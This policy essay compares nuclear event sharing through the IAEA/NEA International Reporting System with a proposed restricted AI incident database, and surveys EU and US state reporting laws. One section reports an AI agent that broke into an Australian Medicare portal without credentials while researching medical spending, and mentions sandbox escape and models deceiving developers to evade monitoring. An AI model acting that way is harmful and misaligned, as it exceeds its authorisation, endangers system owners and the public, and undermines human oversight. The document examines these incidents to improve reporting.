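# Nuclear operating experience sharing and a restricted international AI incident database: where the comparison fails and what could transfer

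## Nuclear event sharing and the AI database modelled on it

In the nuclear industry, operating experience means the lessons people collect from events, faults and near misses at running plants so that others can avoid repeating them. An event is an occurrence at a nuclear installation that the operator reports because it is significant for safety, even if it hurt no one and released no radiation. Other plants can learn as much from a fault that staff caught in time as from one they missed.

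Governments exchange reports of such events through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), run jointly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). The IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* dates the system to 1980 and puts its membership at 37 countries in 2022. Each report describes an event, analyses its cause and sets out the corrective actions and lessons. Each country names authorised users, who submit its reports and pass on those from other countries. The exchange is restricted. The agencies do not publish the reports, which go to named official recipients who decide on further distribution within their own country. Sharing also has some basis in treaty law. The IAEA's safety guide *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* cites Article 19 of the Convention on Nuclear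 Safety on the importance of collecting operating experience and acting on it.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The standard illustration of why plants need each other's experience is a valve that stuck open at two American reactors, eighteen months apart.

Both were pressurised-water reactors, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the core without boiling. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of it opens when pressure climbs too high and should close again when it drops. If the valve sticks open, cooling water escapes through it. Operators can stop the leak by shutting a second valve, the block valve, but they first have to recognise the leak, and the instrument readings are misleading. Pressure falls as expected, but the water level in the pressuriser rises, so an operator who watches the level concludes that the reactor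 has too much water when it is losing water.

This happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse in Ohio, a plant with a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a short record by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the sequence. A false signal in a control system cut off the water supply to one steam generator, and the reactor lost some of its cooling. The relief valve opened and closed nine times before it failed open. The operators interfered with the emergency water pumps, apparently because they trusted the rising level. After 20 to 25 minutes (the official accounts differ slightly), they understood what had happened and closed the block valve. The plant had been running at 9 percent power, and the event had no serious consequences.

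On 28 March 1979 the relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, which also had a B&W reactor. A control room light showed that the valve had been signalled to close, not whether it had closed, so the operators believed it was shut. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators feared that the system was "going solid", or filling completely with water, and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, concluded that the core would have survived despite the stuck valve if the operators had not throttled the pumps. It estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion, assuming that the plant could be repaired.

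Several people saw the danger in the months between. A senior engineer at B&W warned colleagues 13 months before the accident that operators needed more precise instructions, and a B&W memorandum stated that the Davis-Besse event would quite possibly have uncovered the core if it had happened at full power. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make errors. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, independently developed a similar concern and sent his analysis to B&W that April; the company took nine months to reply. None of this reached the other utilities. Relief valves had by then stuck open nine times at B&W plants, and the company had not told its customers. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wrote that the senior engineer's warning "fell between the cracks", although it could have prevented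 the accident if anyone had heeded it.

Some of this is hindsight, because a warning stands out more clearly once the accident it described has happened, and a regulator's files hold many warnings. But the manufacturer and the regulator had both investigated Davis-Besse, so the problem was that the information they had did not reach the people who needed it.

It might not have done much good even if it had arrived. At Three Mile Island, the technical analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instruction in how to screen them. Summaries could take months to reach the right desk and then sit there for months more. The training department gave one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. Any proposal for a new database has to address these problems, because even a perfect filing system would not have fixed them.

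An earlier warning had also come from abroad. On 20 August 1974 a relief valve stuck open at Beznau, in Switzerland, and the American manufacturer Westinghouse wrote an internal report on it within two weeks. Almost five years later, three months after Three Mile Island, an NRC staff member drew attention to that report in *Additional Precursor Event* (Lanning, 1979). He wrote that the event resembled the accident and could have given some insight into how the level indicator behaves when a relief valve fails open. He listed the Westinghouse report as proprietary. That September the NRC mailed it to every licensed operator of a power reactor in the United States, under *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences* (1979). B&W's customers could not have counted on their own supplier to tell them about the report, since it was a competitor's document about a foreign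 plant. A channel between governments, such as the IRS, might have carried it, but the IRS did not open until 1980.

### What a restricted AI database would be

A restricted international AI incident database would set up the same kind of channel. An AI incident is a case in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside its authorisation. Governments would file reports based on what companies told them, and only named officials in other participating governments would read them. Those officials could then warn the companies, laboratories or infrastructure operators in their own country that might be affected.

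Suppose a company finds during testing that its model can get out of a test environment meant to be sealed, through a flaw in widely used software. The company tells its own government, which files a report. A second government reads the report and alerts a developer in its country that uses the same software. The public would not see the report, which would keep confidential the internal logs, the company's technical secrets, and any steps that would let a reader reproduce the failure before others had fixed the flaw.

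The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) presents alongside competing definitions, covers events in which an AI system caused harm or infringed human rights. An AI counterpart of Davis-Besse would not meet the harm part of this definition, because Davis-Besse had no serious consequences. The public AI Incident Database also includes near harm. A database meant to catch precursors before an accident needs at least that wider scope, and should probably also include cases in which a system exceeded its authorisation without harming anyone.

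Public collections of AI incidents already exist, but they rely on news coverage. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, and the AIAAIC Repository, begun in 2019, depend on people submitting media reports, according to a survey in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Agarwal and Nene counted 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024. Four named individuals had submitted about half of them, and the *Guardian* was the most frequent source. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also follows news coverage, and at that time it took no open submissions. These collections are open to everyone and can show which kinds of harm reach the news. They are poorly suited to recording near misses inside companies, or the technical causes of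 failures that companies have not explained to anyone.

### Who proposed the nuclear model

People have compared AI incident sharing with nuclear power for some years, mostly in passing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by researchers from companies, universities and think tanks, recommended that AI developers share more information about incidents. It recognised that developers would hesitate, because a company that discloses an incident harms its own reputation while everybody else gets the benefit. It therefore proposed a trusted neutral third party that would collect private information under a non-disclosure agreement and anonymise it, together with a protected database for the incidents that stayed private. It named the nuclear and cybersecurity industries as fields where incident sharing was more mature, but left the lessons to future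 work. The proposed third party need not be a government, which is one difference from the IRS.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, traces it to the same comparison. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that the idea in late 2018 was that aviation and nuclear power systematically collect records of their failures, while AI companies had no such shared record. Eight years on, he finds that companies and governments have not contributed their own incident data in the way he had hoped. He thinks the main obstacle for companies is legal, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use a candid written account of how a product caused harm. He recommends that governments start with security incidents, because officials have long shared information about software flaws, and widen the scope later. H.R. 9333, a bill that had just been introduced in the US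 Congress, would define the kinds of incident and open a path to federal reporting.

Other proposals draw on other industries. Dixon and Frase looked at healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and argued for a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with an independent agency to investigate serious cases. Agarwal and Nene drew on aviation and cybersecurity, and wanted international standards bodies to develop common frameworks for reporting. Even McGregor explains why reporting systems work by citing aviation's practice of learning from a first failure without punishing anyone for it. The nuclear model has therefore had prominent mentions but little supporting argument. It deserves more, because governments use the IRS to send one another confidential accounts of what went wrong in their own countries, which a national aviation regulator or a public website doesn't offer.

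### Four conditions to test

Four features of nuclear power might explain why the exchange is workable, and AI appears to have none of them in the same form. Whether the nuclear exchange depends on them and whether AI actually lacks them are both open questions.

A nuclear plant's operator needs a licence from the state, which can make event reporting a condition of that licence. This condition does not guarantee good reports. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found repeated omissions and inadequate failure analyses in the event reports from Unit 2. The most capable general-purpose AI models come from a few private companies, known as frontier developers. According to McGregor, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require incident reports only for the most serious or safety-critical cases. A developer with no operating licence at stake might therefore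 keep the instructive incidents to itself, but this claim needs testing.

An IRS report also passes between countries that each have a nuclear regulator. The sending country's regulator can question the operator and check its account, and the receiving country's regulator can order its own plants to look for the same fault. AI companies deploy a single model across much of the world, often from one country. A government that learns of a fault in a foreign model may have no authority over the company that could repair it, so many countries might receive reports they could do little with. The company's home government may also be slow to hear about harm that occurred elsewhere.

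Davis-Besse was a warning for Three Mile Island because the two plants had reactors from the same manufacturer, with the same kind of valve and the same misleading symptom. Engineers call this a generic fault, one likely to exist at other sites because they share a design, component, supplier or practice. AI complicates this idea. A fault in a model reaches all its users at once, and the developer may be able to correct it centrally without telling another government anything. Competing developers build their models separately and guard the details, so it is hard for an outsider to judge whether one company's fault is also another's. AI incidents also vary widely. McGregor's examples include a camera that read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate and a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and it is not obvious what the maker of one would learn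 from the other.

Finally, nuclear failures are largely physical, though not entirely. A full description of why a valve stuck gives a reader little help in making another one stick. With AI, an exact account of how someone got a model to misbehave may serve as instructions for doing it again. Such dual-use information helps defenders prevent a failure and helps attackers cause one. The account may also expose trade secrets about how the company built the model. But nuclear failures can also involve more than equipment, and reports on them can also contain commercial secrets. A valve failed at Three Mile Island, but the damage to the core came from a misleading light, poor training and a mistaken belief about water. The Beznau report, which described a stuck valve, was proprietary.

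## How a report moves through the International Reporting System

It helps to know who must report, who chooses to, and how long the process takes before judging whether AI lacks what makes the nuclear exchange work. A hypothetical event like the one at Davis-Besse illustrates how a report travels. On 1 March the relief valve on an American reactor's pressuriser sticks open. The emergency pumps start and inject water, the operators recognise the leak and shut the block valve within a few minutes, and no one is harmed. A plant in Spain has the same model of valve. Several people must act before its staff hear about the problem, and the law requires only some of them to do so.

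### The plant tells its own regulator

Two US federal rules require the licensee, the company licensed by the NRC to run the plant, to report the event to the agency. 10 CFR 50.72 covers the first alert, which is made by telephone. As amended in 2000, the rule allows at most one hour after the plant declares an emergency, four hours for events such as an injection of emergency cooling water, and eight hours for some less urgent ones, such as the discovery that a safety barrier has seriously degraded. The stuck valve set off the emergency pumps, so the company has four hours.

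10 CFR 50.73 requires a written licensee event report within 60 days of discovery, in this case by 30 April. The company has to explain what happened and why, what it meant for safety, and what it is doing to prevent a repeat. It also has to mention any similar events it knows of, but only those at the same plant. Neither rule requires it to tell anyone abroad.

Even companies that have been filing reports for decades are sometimes unsure what is reportable. The NRC has revised its *Event Reporting Guidelines*, which explain the two rules, three times and supplemented them twice since 1998, most recently in September 2024. Other countries set different deadlines. The Swiss ordinance, as reproduced by Omnilex, requires a plant to telephone the regulator immediately about a serious incident and send an event report within 36 hours. For an ordinary reportable event, the plant has 24 hours to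 telephone and 30 days to report in writing.

### The regulator decides what to send abroad

The NRC now knows about the valve. The report goes further only if the national coordinator submits it to the IRS. Each country names a person or office as coordinator to send its reports to the system and distribute the ones it receives. *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (NEA and IAEA, 2020) explains that a country submits a report when its coordinator considers the event to be of international interest. Most of what licensees tell their regulators never becomes an IRS report.

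*The Role of the UK National Coordinators* (2021), published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes how the coordinators choose events to report. The government appoints them from ONR's staff. They search ONR's incident database, where they can filter events by severity, and they should meet licensees regularly to look for candidates. ONR advises that the best criterion is whether an event taught anybody something new. A serious event with a familiar cause may therefore be less worth sending than a trivial one with a surprising cause.

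The coordinators do not usually write the reports. Licensees have written most of the British ones because they know the most about what happened. The coordinator should consult the licensee before making any substantial change in response to IAEA comments on a draft. A company therefore often drafts the account of its own mistake, and it has reasons to describe that mistake kindly. As a safeguard, the regulator has its own file on the event and inspectors who know the site. An international body that received reports directly from companies would have neither.

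### The rules in the OECD text

The coordinator sends the report to the secretariat. The founding rules, in an appendix to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant Incident Reporting System*, made the NEA a clearing house that would collect reports from participating countries and send them to all the others.

A country should send an initial report as soon as practicable. This can be a short description with any preliminary assessment, due within one month of the event or its discovery, or a detailed report, normally due within three months. A country that sends the short description first is still expected to send the detailed report. The secretariat has three working days to forward each report it receives. For the valve that stuck on 1 March, a short report would be due by 1 April and a detailed one by 1 June, a month after the company's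 written report to the NRC.

The 1977 event at Davis-Besse would have met several of the reporting criteria, had there been a system to report it to. The criteria give the loss of a relief valve's function as an example, and they also cover personnel errors, incidents with implications for similar facilities, and incidents without significant consequences that come close to being near misses. A series of incidents can also be reportable even when no single one of them matters much.

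Reports go out as "Restricted" by default. This was the OECD's routine classification for its documents, so it implied less secrecy than the word suggests. The receiving authority may share a restricted report within its own country, but only for official use. If the sending country asks for "Confidential" instead, the report goes only to organisations and people on an agreed list, who need that country's permission to pass it on.

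A country can ask for more information about an incident through the secretariat, and every participant receives the answer. The secretariat can also approach a government about an incident it has learned of from another source, if the incident seems to meet the reporting criteria. It cannot require a reply, but the government will know that the secretariat is aware of the incident.

A country with no nuclear plant can join as an observer. It receives the reports and in return agrees to file its own if it ever acquires a reactor, so it can learn before it builds anything. In an AI database modelled on the IRS, many governments might remain observers indefinitely, because their countries have users of advanced models but no company that trains them. They might still have incidents to report, since harm can occur where the users are.

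### What later guidelines changed

The two agencies have replaced the working guidelines several times. They first issued a joint edition (IAEA, 1998). The IAEA's *IRS Guidelines* (2010) followed, and the 70-page *IRS Guidelines* (2022) replaced those. The IAEA also issued a new edition of its *Manual for IRS Coding* (2022), which covers the codes that make reports searchable. While the 2022 revision was under way, the NEA and IAEA said it was meant to give countries more guidance on which types of events to report, which suggests that members still needed help with this after some forty years of reporting.

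The largest changes from the OECD text came before the 2022 edition. The OECD wanted countries to report any incident that met the criteria, but by 2020 the agencies described reporting as the coordinator's choice. By then the one-month report had also become an option for time-sensitive information, followed by a main report and, if more came to light, a follow-up. The OECD text dealt with operating experience from thermal reactors, the type in nearly all commercial plants. By 2021 the scope had widened, and ONR described a system for all civilian nuclear power plants, including those under construction or being dismantled.

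In 2023, a year after the current guidelines came out, the IAEA moved the IRS onto a new web platform, together with its databases for research reactors and for fuel facilities such as enrichment plants. The fuel database is called the Fuel Incident Notification and Analysis System (FINAS), and the guidelines for it that the IAEA (2024) published jointly with the NEA describe in some detail how reports are handled. IAEA staff review each new report for completeness and quality, generally within 30 days, and send any comments to the national coordinator. If the coordinator doesn't answer within another 30 days, the staff publish the original version on the platform.

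The IRS has its own guidelines, so its timetable may differ. But if reactor reports move at the same pace, a detailed report filed on 1 June would reach Spain around the start of July, or at the end of July if the Americans left the IAEA's comments unanswered. The OECD text allowed three working days for this stage. Some delay is probably acceptable for reactor reports, because it makes them understandable to foreigners and a valve design stays in service for decades. It would be much harder to justify for a software flaw that an attacker, or another AI system, could exploit within days.

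### What happens at the receiving end

When the report appears on the platform, registered users get an email. The Spanish coordinator should make sure it reaches the people who can use it, in this case the regulator's specialists and the company with the same valve. The regulator can ask or order the plant to inspect the valve. The company can also act without being asked, and under the FINAS guidelines the operating organisation has overall responsibility for using other people's experience.

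The IRS does not oblige either of them to act. FINAS has an optional "Country Actions" feature, where a government can record what it did in response to someone else's report. Three Mile Island's staff failed at this stage, leaving summaries unread for months, and there is some evidence that the problem persists. NEA and IAEA found that countries were still reporting events similar to ones from previous years, and concluded that plants had not always applied the earlier lessons. They did not publish a count of these repeats, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is. Some plants may also have acted on the first report and had a similar event for another reason.

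The coordinators also meet in person once a year. According to the IAEA's *Technical Meeting for National Coordinators of the International Reporting System*, an information sheet for the October 2024 meeting in Vienna, participants spent most of that week presenting and discussing recent events. Regulators, their technical advisers and representatives of operating organisations could attend, but every participant needed an official nomination. The presentations were shared only with participants, for official use. The coordinators and their alternates met separately on Thursday afternoon to discuss how the system is run.

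Any event presented at that meeting also had to go into the database. The rule is useful because people will often describe in a closed room what they would hesitate to write down, and without the rule, only those who attended would learn from the event.

Every few years the agencies publish a digest for the public, called a Blue Book, which draws general lessons from the reports of a given period. The first appeared in 2000 and the seventh in 2020. The 2020 edition was the first to sort the reports into human performance, equipment, and management and oversight. It summarises six events in detail and makes no comparisons between countries. It came out more than two years after the period it covers, too late for a plant to rely on it for warnings, but it gives outsiders some idea of what the closed system contains.

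### Is it a system for regulators only?

Calling the IRS regulator-only is partly accurate. Governments appoint the coordinators, the coordinators file the reports, and nobody can read them without official approval. Regulators also need the system more than plant operators do. NEA and IAEA point out that operators typically have several sources of operating experience, including some they manage themselves, while regulators have fewer.

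The readership is much wider, though. The IAEA says its incident reporting systems are meant for organisations including utilities, vendors, research establishments and technical universities. Including vendors makes sense because the manufacturer of a faulty valve knows which other plants bought the same model, and a regulator may not.

The clearest description of who can log in today is in the guidelines for FINAS, whose platform the IRS has shared since 2023. There are two kinds of account. National coordinators can read every report, and can upload and edit those from their own country. "Generic users" can only read. The joint secretariat of the two agencies grants generic accounts at the request of the member state or its coordinator, and with the state's approval the holders can include operators, vendors, technical support organisations and researchers. The 2020 description of the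 IRS is consistent with this, since it says passwords are given out according to a user's need to know. In Britain, the coordinators handle requests for access and can ask the IAEA to add or remove a user.

Control over onward distribution seems to have tightened. The OECD text left domestic circulation of a restricted report to the receiving authority. ONR now warns British users that the databases' terms forbid them to share the information with anyone who is not an authorised user. Under the FINAS guidelines, a user must get the IAEA's consent, through the national coordinator, before showing a foreign report to an outsider. A government still decides who in its country sees the reports, but now mainly by deciding who gets an account.

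An event can be public in the United States even if the IRS report on it is restricted. Anyone can read about the stuck valve on the NRC's website, for example. The NRC's *Event Notification Reports* has yearly indexes going back to 1999, and its *United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) lists licensee event reports among the agency's publicly released records.

Although the United States publishes its reports, the system keeps its copies closed. The agencies say that restriction encourages openness within the nuclear community, including the disclosure of incident details. That is plausible for countries that publish less than the United States does, since a country may be franker about causes with specialists than with journalists. However, the agencies offer no evidence for the effect, and the American practice shows that a country can publish a great deal at home and still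 take part. Governments with different disclosure laws could therefore probably share an AI incident database. They would only have to agree on how to treat what they receive from each other, not on how much to tell the public.

### How old the system is, and how much passes through it

Sources give four different years for the start of the IRS. According to the NEA and IAEA, the NEA established the system in 1978, OECD countries formally approved it in 1981, and the IAEA extended it to its own members with nuclear power programmes in 1983. The IAEA's web page gives 1980. The OECD text explains most of the difference. It describes reporting on a trial basis since 1980, and it must date from 1983 or later because it cites a report from that year. Probably, then, the NEA began work on the system in 1978, the first reports came in 1980, and governments made the system permanent between 1981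 and 1983. Even if the system dates from 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, countries may not have been able to send a warning through it in time.

Countries filed 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, or 82 a year. (The yearly figures in the same publication add up to 249, but the difference is too small to matter here.) The text puts the number of participating countries at 35, though the accompanying list has 36 names, including China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. With 35 members, the average is 2.3 reports per country per year. Roughly 450 power reactors were operating worldwide at the time, so there were about 0.18 reports per reactor-year, or one IRS report per reactor every five or six years.

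Countries used to file more reports. They filed 231 in 1985, the most in any year, and averaged about 168 a year from 1981 to 1989. From 2000 to 2018 the average was about 80, although the world had more reactors by then. Plants may have become safer, coordinators may have become more selective, or governments may have put less effort into reporting. The count alone does not show why the number fell, and the agencies warn against using the number of reports as a measure of safety.

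The yearly report counts end in 2018, when 77 reports brought the total to just over 4,300, and there are few newer figures. According to NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems*, 35 people from 23 countries, the European Commission and the IAEA attended the annual meeting in autumn 2025, where country representatives gave more than 20 presentations on recent events. If there were still 37 members, as in 2022, more than a third of them sent nobody.

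These numbers are small for a system that covers a worldwide industry. This is partly intentional, because a large part of what the IRS provides is selection by people who know the subject. An average member writes two or three reports a year and receives about eighty, which a few specialists can read properly. If AI companies reported every time a model did something it shouldn't have, the receiving governments could easily get thousands of reports, and would face the same problem as Three Mile Island's training department on a larger scale.

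### What the licence adds

A coordinator can select only events that the regulator has heard about. The licence helps with this in three ways. First, because every power reactor needs a licence, the NRC has a complete list of the plants that should be reporting to it. If one of them sends no reports for a long time, the NRC can see that and ask why.

The regulator can also discover events through its own inspections. The NRC oversees 95 reactors, and its baseline programme involves thousands of hours of inspection for each, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. A company considering leaving out an awkward event has to consider that inspectors may find the repair records or hear about the event from the people who made the repair.

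The NRC can fine a company that breaks the reporting rules and, in a serious case, suspend or revoke its licence. The agency's 2026 national report lists an enforcement programme, a process for petitioning it to take enforcement action, and an allegation programme for people who want to raise safety concerns. The petitions and allegations do not depend on the company's honesty. These measures do not guarantee a good report, as the record of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 showed, but they make it risky for a company to hide an event altogether.

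National law can require operators to report incidents, but countries are not legally bound to share those reports internationally. The OECD treats its Council's recommendations as political commitments that governments are expected to do their best to meet. This one recommends that authorities exchange information "in accordance with their own rules" and sets no penalty for a country that files nothing. Britain comes close to requiring international reporting. Every nuclear site there must have incident arrangements under Licence Condition 7, and ONR expects these to include reporting to the IAEA's systems. But this is ONR's published expectation of how companies should meet a national duty, and no foreign government could enforce it.

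The Convention on Nuclear Safety makes the commitment somewhat firmer. Article 19 obliges parties to take appropriate steps so that existing mechanisms are used to share important experience, but it leaves them to judge which experience is important. Parties do not always meet the treaty's more definite obligations. Thirteen submitted no national report for the 2026 review meeting, according to the Convention's *Summary Report* (2026). At least one of them, Angola, has no nuclear power plant, so the gap may matter less than it appears to.

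The international part of the IRS is therefore quite modest, consisting of a recommendation, a set of guidelines, a database and an annual meeting. Governments could agree on an equivalent for AI without much difficulty, and it would be just as voluntary. The domestic part would take longer to copy, because it requires a company to phone the regulator within four hours and a regulator that can find out if the company didn't.

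## Who must report an AI incident, and to which government

In June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had asked this one to research medical spending. The break-in hurt nobody, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records. Like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the break-in was a mild event that other people had good reason to hear about. OpenAI told the Australian government 83 days later, in an email to a public inbox.

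### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

Most of the dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released through the Australian parliament in November, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them in a timeline.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The agent was an internal one and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

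Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Australian break-in at the time. In July other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and OpenAI then searched the records of its earlier tests and training runs. Its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the break-in, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

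The email reached Services Australia's public inbox for reports of security flaws at 2.42 am on 10 September. Staff first saw it the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute were told nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the break-in public on 23 September. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Two days after the announcement, the government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, why nobody detected the intrusion and whether OpenAI is criminally liable.

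For the first 54 of the 83 days, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. A reporting deadline couldn't have shortened that period, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. When a valve sticks in a power plant, the control room staff see the pressure fall, even if they misread the cause. OpenAI found the break-in only because a different incident led it to review earlier activity. An AI database would therefore get late reports even from honest companies, unless they were also pushed to monitor their agents as they run. A deadline could have shortened the remaining 29 days. A named official responsible for receiving such notices could have saved most of the nine days that the Australian government then took to inform its own senior people.

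The choice of inbox was probably routine rather than careless. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. Under that policy, OpenAI tells the owner privately, generally through a channel the owner has set up, and promises no timetable for going public. The email to Services Australia fits this pattern and described a "security vulnerability". The procedure is sensible for a researcher who has found a flaw, but much less suitable for a company whose own system has already exploited one.

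### A developer in one country and a victim in another

In the hypothetical valve case, the American plant had to tell the NRC, and the NRC could send a report that would reach the Spanish regulator. No similar reporting chain connected OpenAI to Services Australia. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's AI safety law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. Neither arrangement gives OpenAI an Australian regulator to notify, so the company had to decide for itself whom to tell, and it told the owner of the server.

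Notifying only one owner also left out others who may have needed the warning. Albanese said that the agent might have affected three other systems, two of which belonged to the states of Victoria and New South Wales. A tip sent to a federal agency does not alert a state health department. In the nuclear system, a national coordinator would have passed the warning on.

The Medicare case suggests that worldwide deployment is not the only problem for national regulators, because an agent can cause an incident in a country where it was never deployed. OpenAI had not deployed this agent in Australia or, as far as the public accounts show, released it anywhere. Even if Australia had banned every OpenAI product, the agent could still have reached the portal over the internet. A government that regulates only what companies sell in its territory would miss such an incident.

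Australia has some authority here. Breaking into a government computer may be a crime whoever does it, and the taskforce is examining that possibility. But a criminal inquiry starts after the damage and gives the company a reason to be guarded. A reporting system needs companies to be candid even when they might face prosecution.

### Singapore asks for immediate notice

On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand what was happening in real time. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, responded two days later that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is confident that it has identified an incident. He set no deadline, and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore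 would set one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

The word "confident" weakens this promise because it lets the company decide when the reporting period begins. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI should have told Australia much faster. He also described a real difficulty in that some governments want a deep analysis before anyone contacts them, while others want to know at once. The nuclear rules avoid this choice by requiring a phone call within hours and a written analysis within weeks. AI companies could likewise send a short notice marked as unconfirmed and a fuller account later. This would lead to false alarms. OpenAI's review covered 50 petabytes of data, with an AI system flagging material for people to examine, and many of the flags presumably didn't point to real incidents.

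Singapore's request also differs from what the IRS does. Singapore wants a warning when an incident affects it, while the IRS works more slowly and collects lessons for countries that the event did not affect. A database copied from the IRS would not have met the request, although the same officials could handle both warnings and lessons.

For now, governments are making separate arrangements. OpenAI is working with Australia on recommendations for formal reporting protocols. Anthropic, another American developer, has signed an agreement with Singapore that covers exchanges on incident response. If five developers each made such an agreement with forty governments, there would be 200 agreements, probably with different definitions and deadlines. Lehane said OpenAI would support reporting rules in legislation and, eventually, international standards, with each government free to set its own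 deadline.

### What the laws require

Some governments already require AI incident reporting by law, and the European Union's AI Act (2024) has the broadest definition of what to report. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (in practice, the most capable models) to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

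The Act sets no deadline in days for these providers, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does for companies that choose to sign it, and OpenAI has signed all of it. The time runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the limits as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Article 73 of the Act will require makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred. Most of these duties instead send the report to the developer's regulator, wherever the harm was.

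California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
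- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by its scale (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident) and by its source, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

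A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law fairly closely but give companies less time to report. The final RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, brought some key definitions into line with California's but kept a 72-hour limit (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), written when the governor and legislature had agreed on the main terms, says the 72 hours run from when the company determines that an incident occurred. In Illinois, they run from when the company learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one occurred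 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The Illinois wording is stricter because a company in New York can spend weeks investigating before it "determines" anything. The Illinois duties begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026) gives the fines.

| Law | Duty begins | Time to report | Recipient | Maximum fine |
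|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
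| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | A state agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

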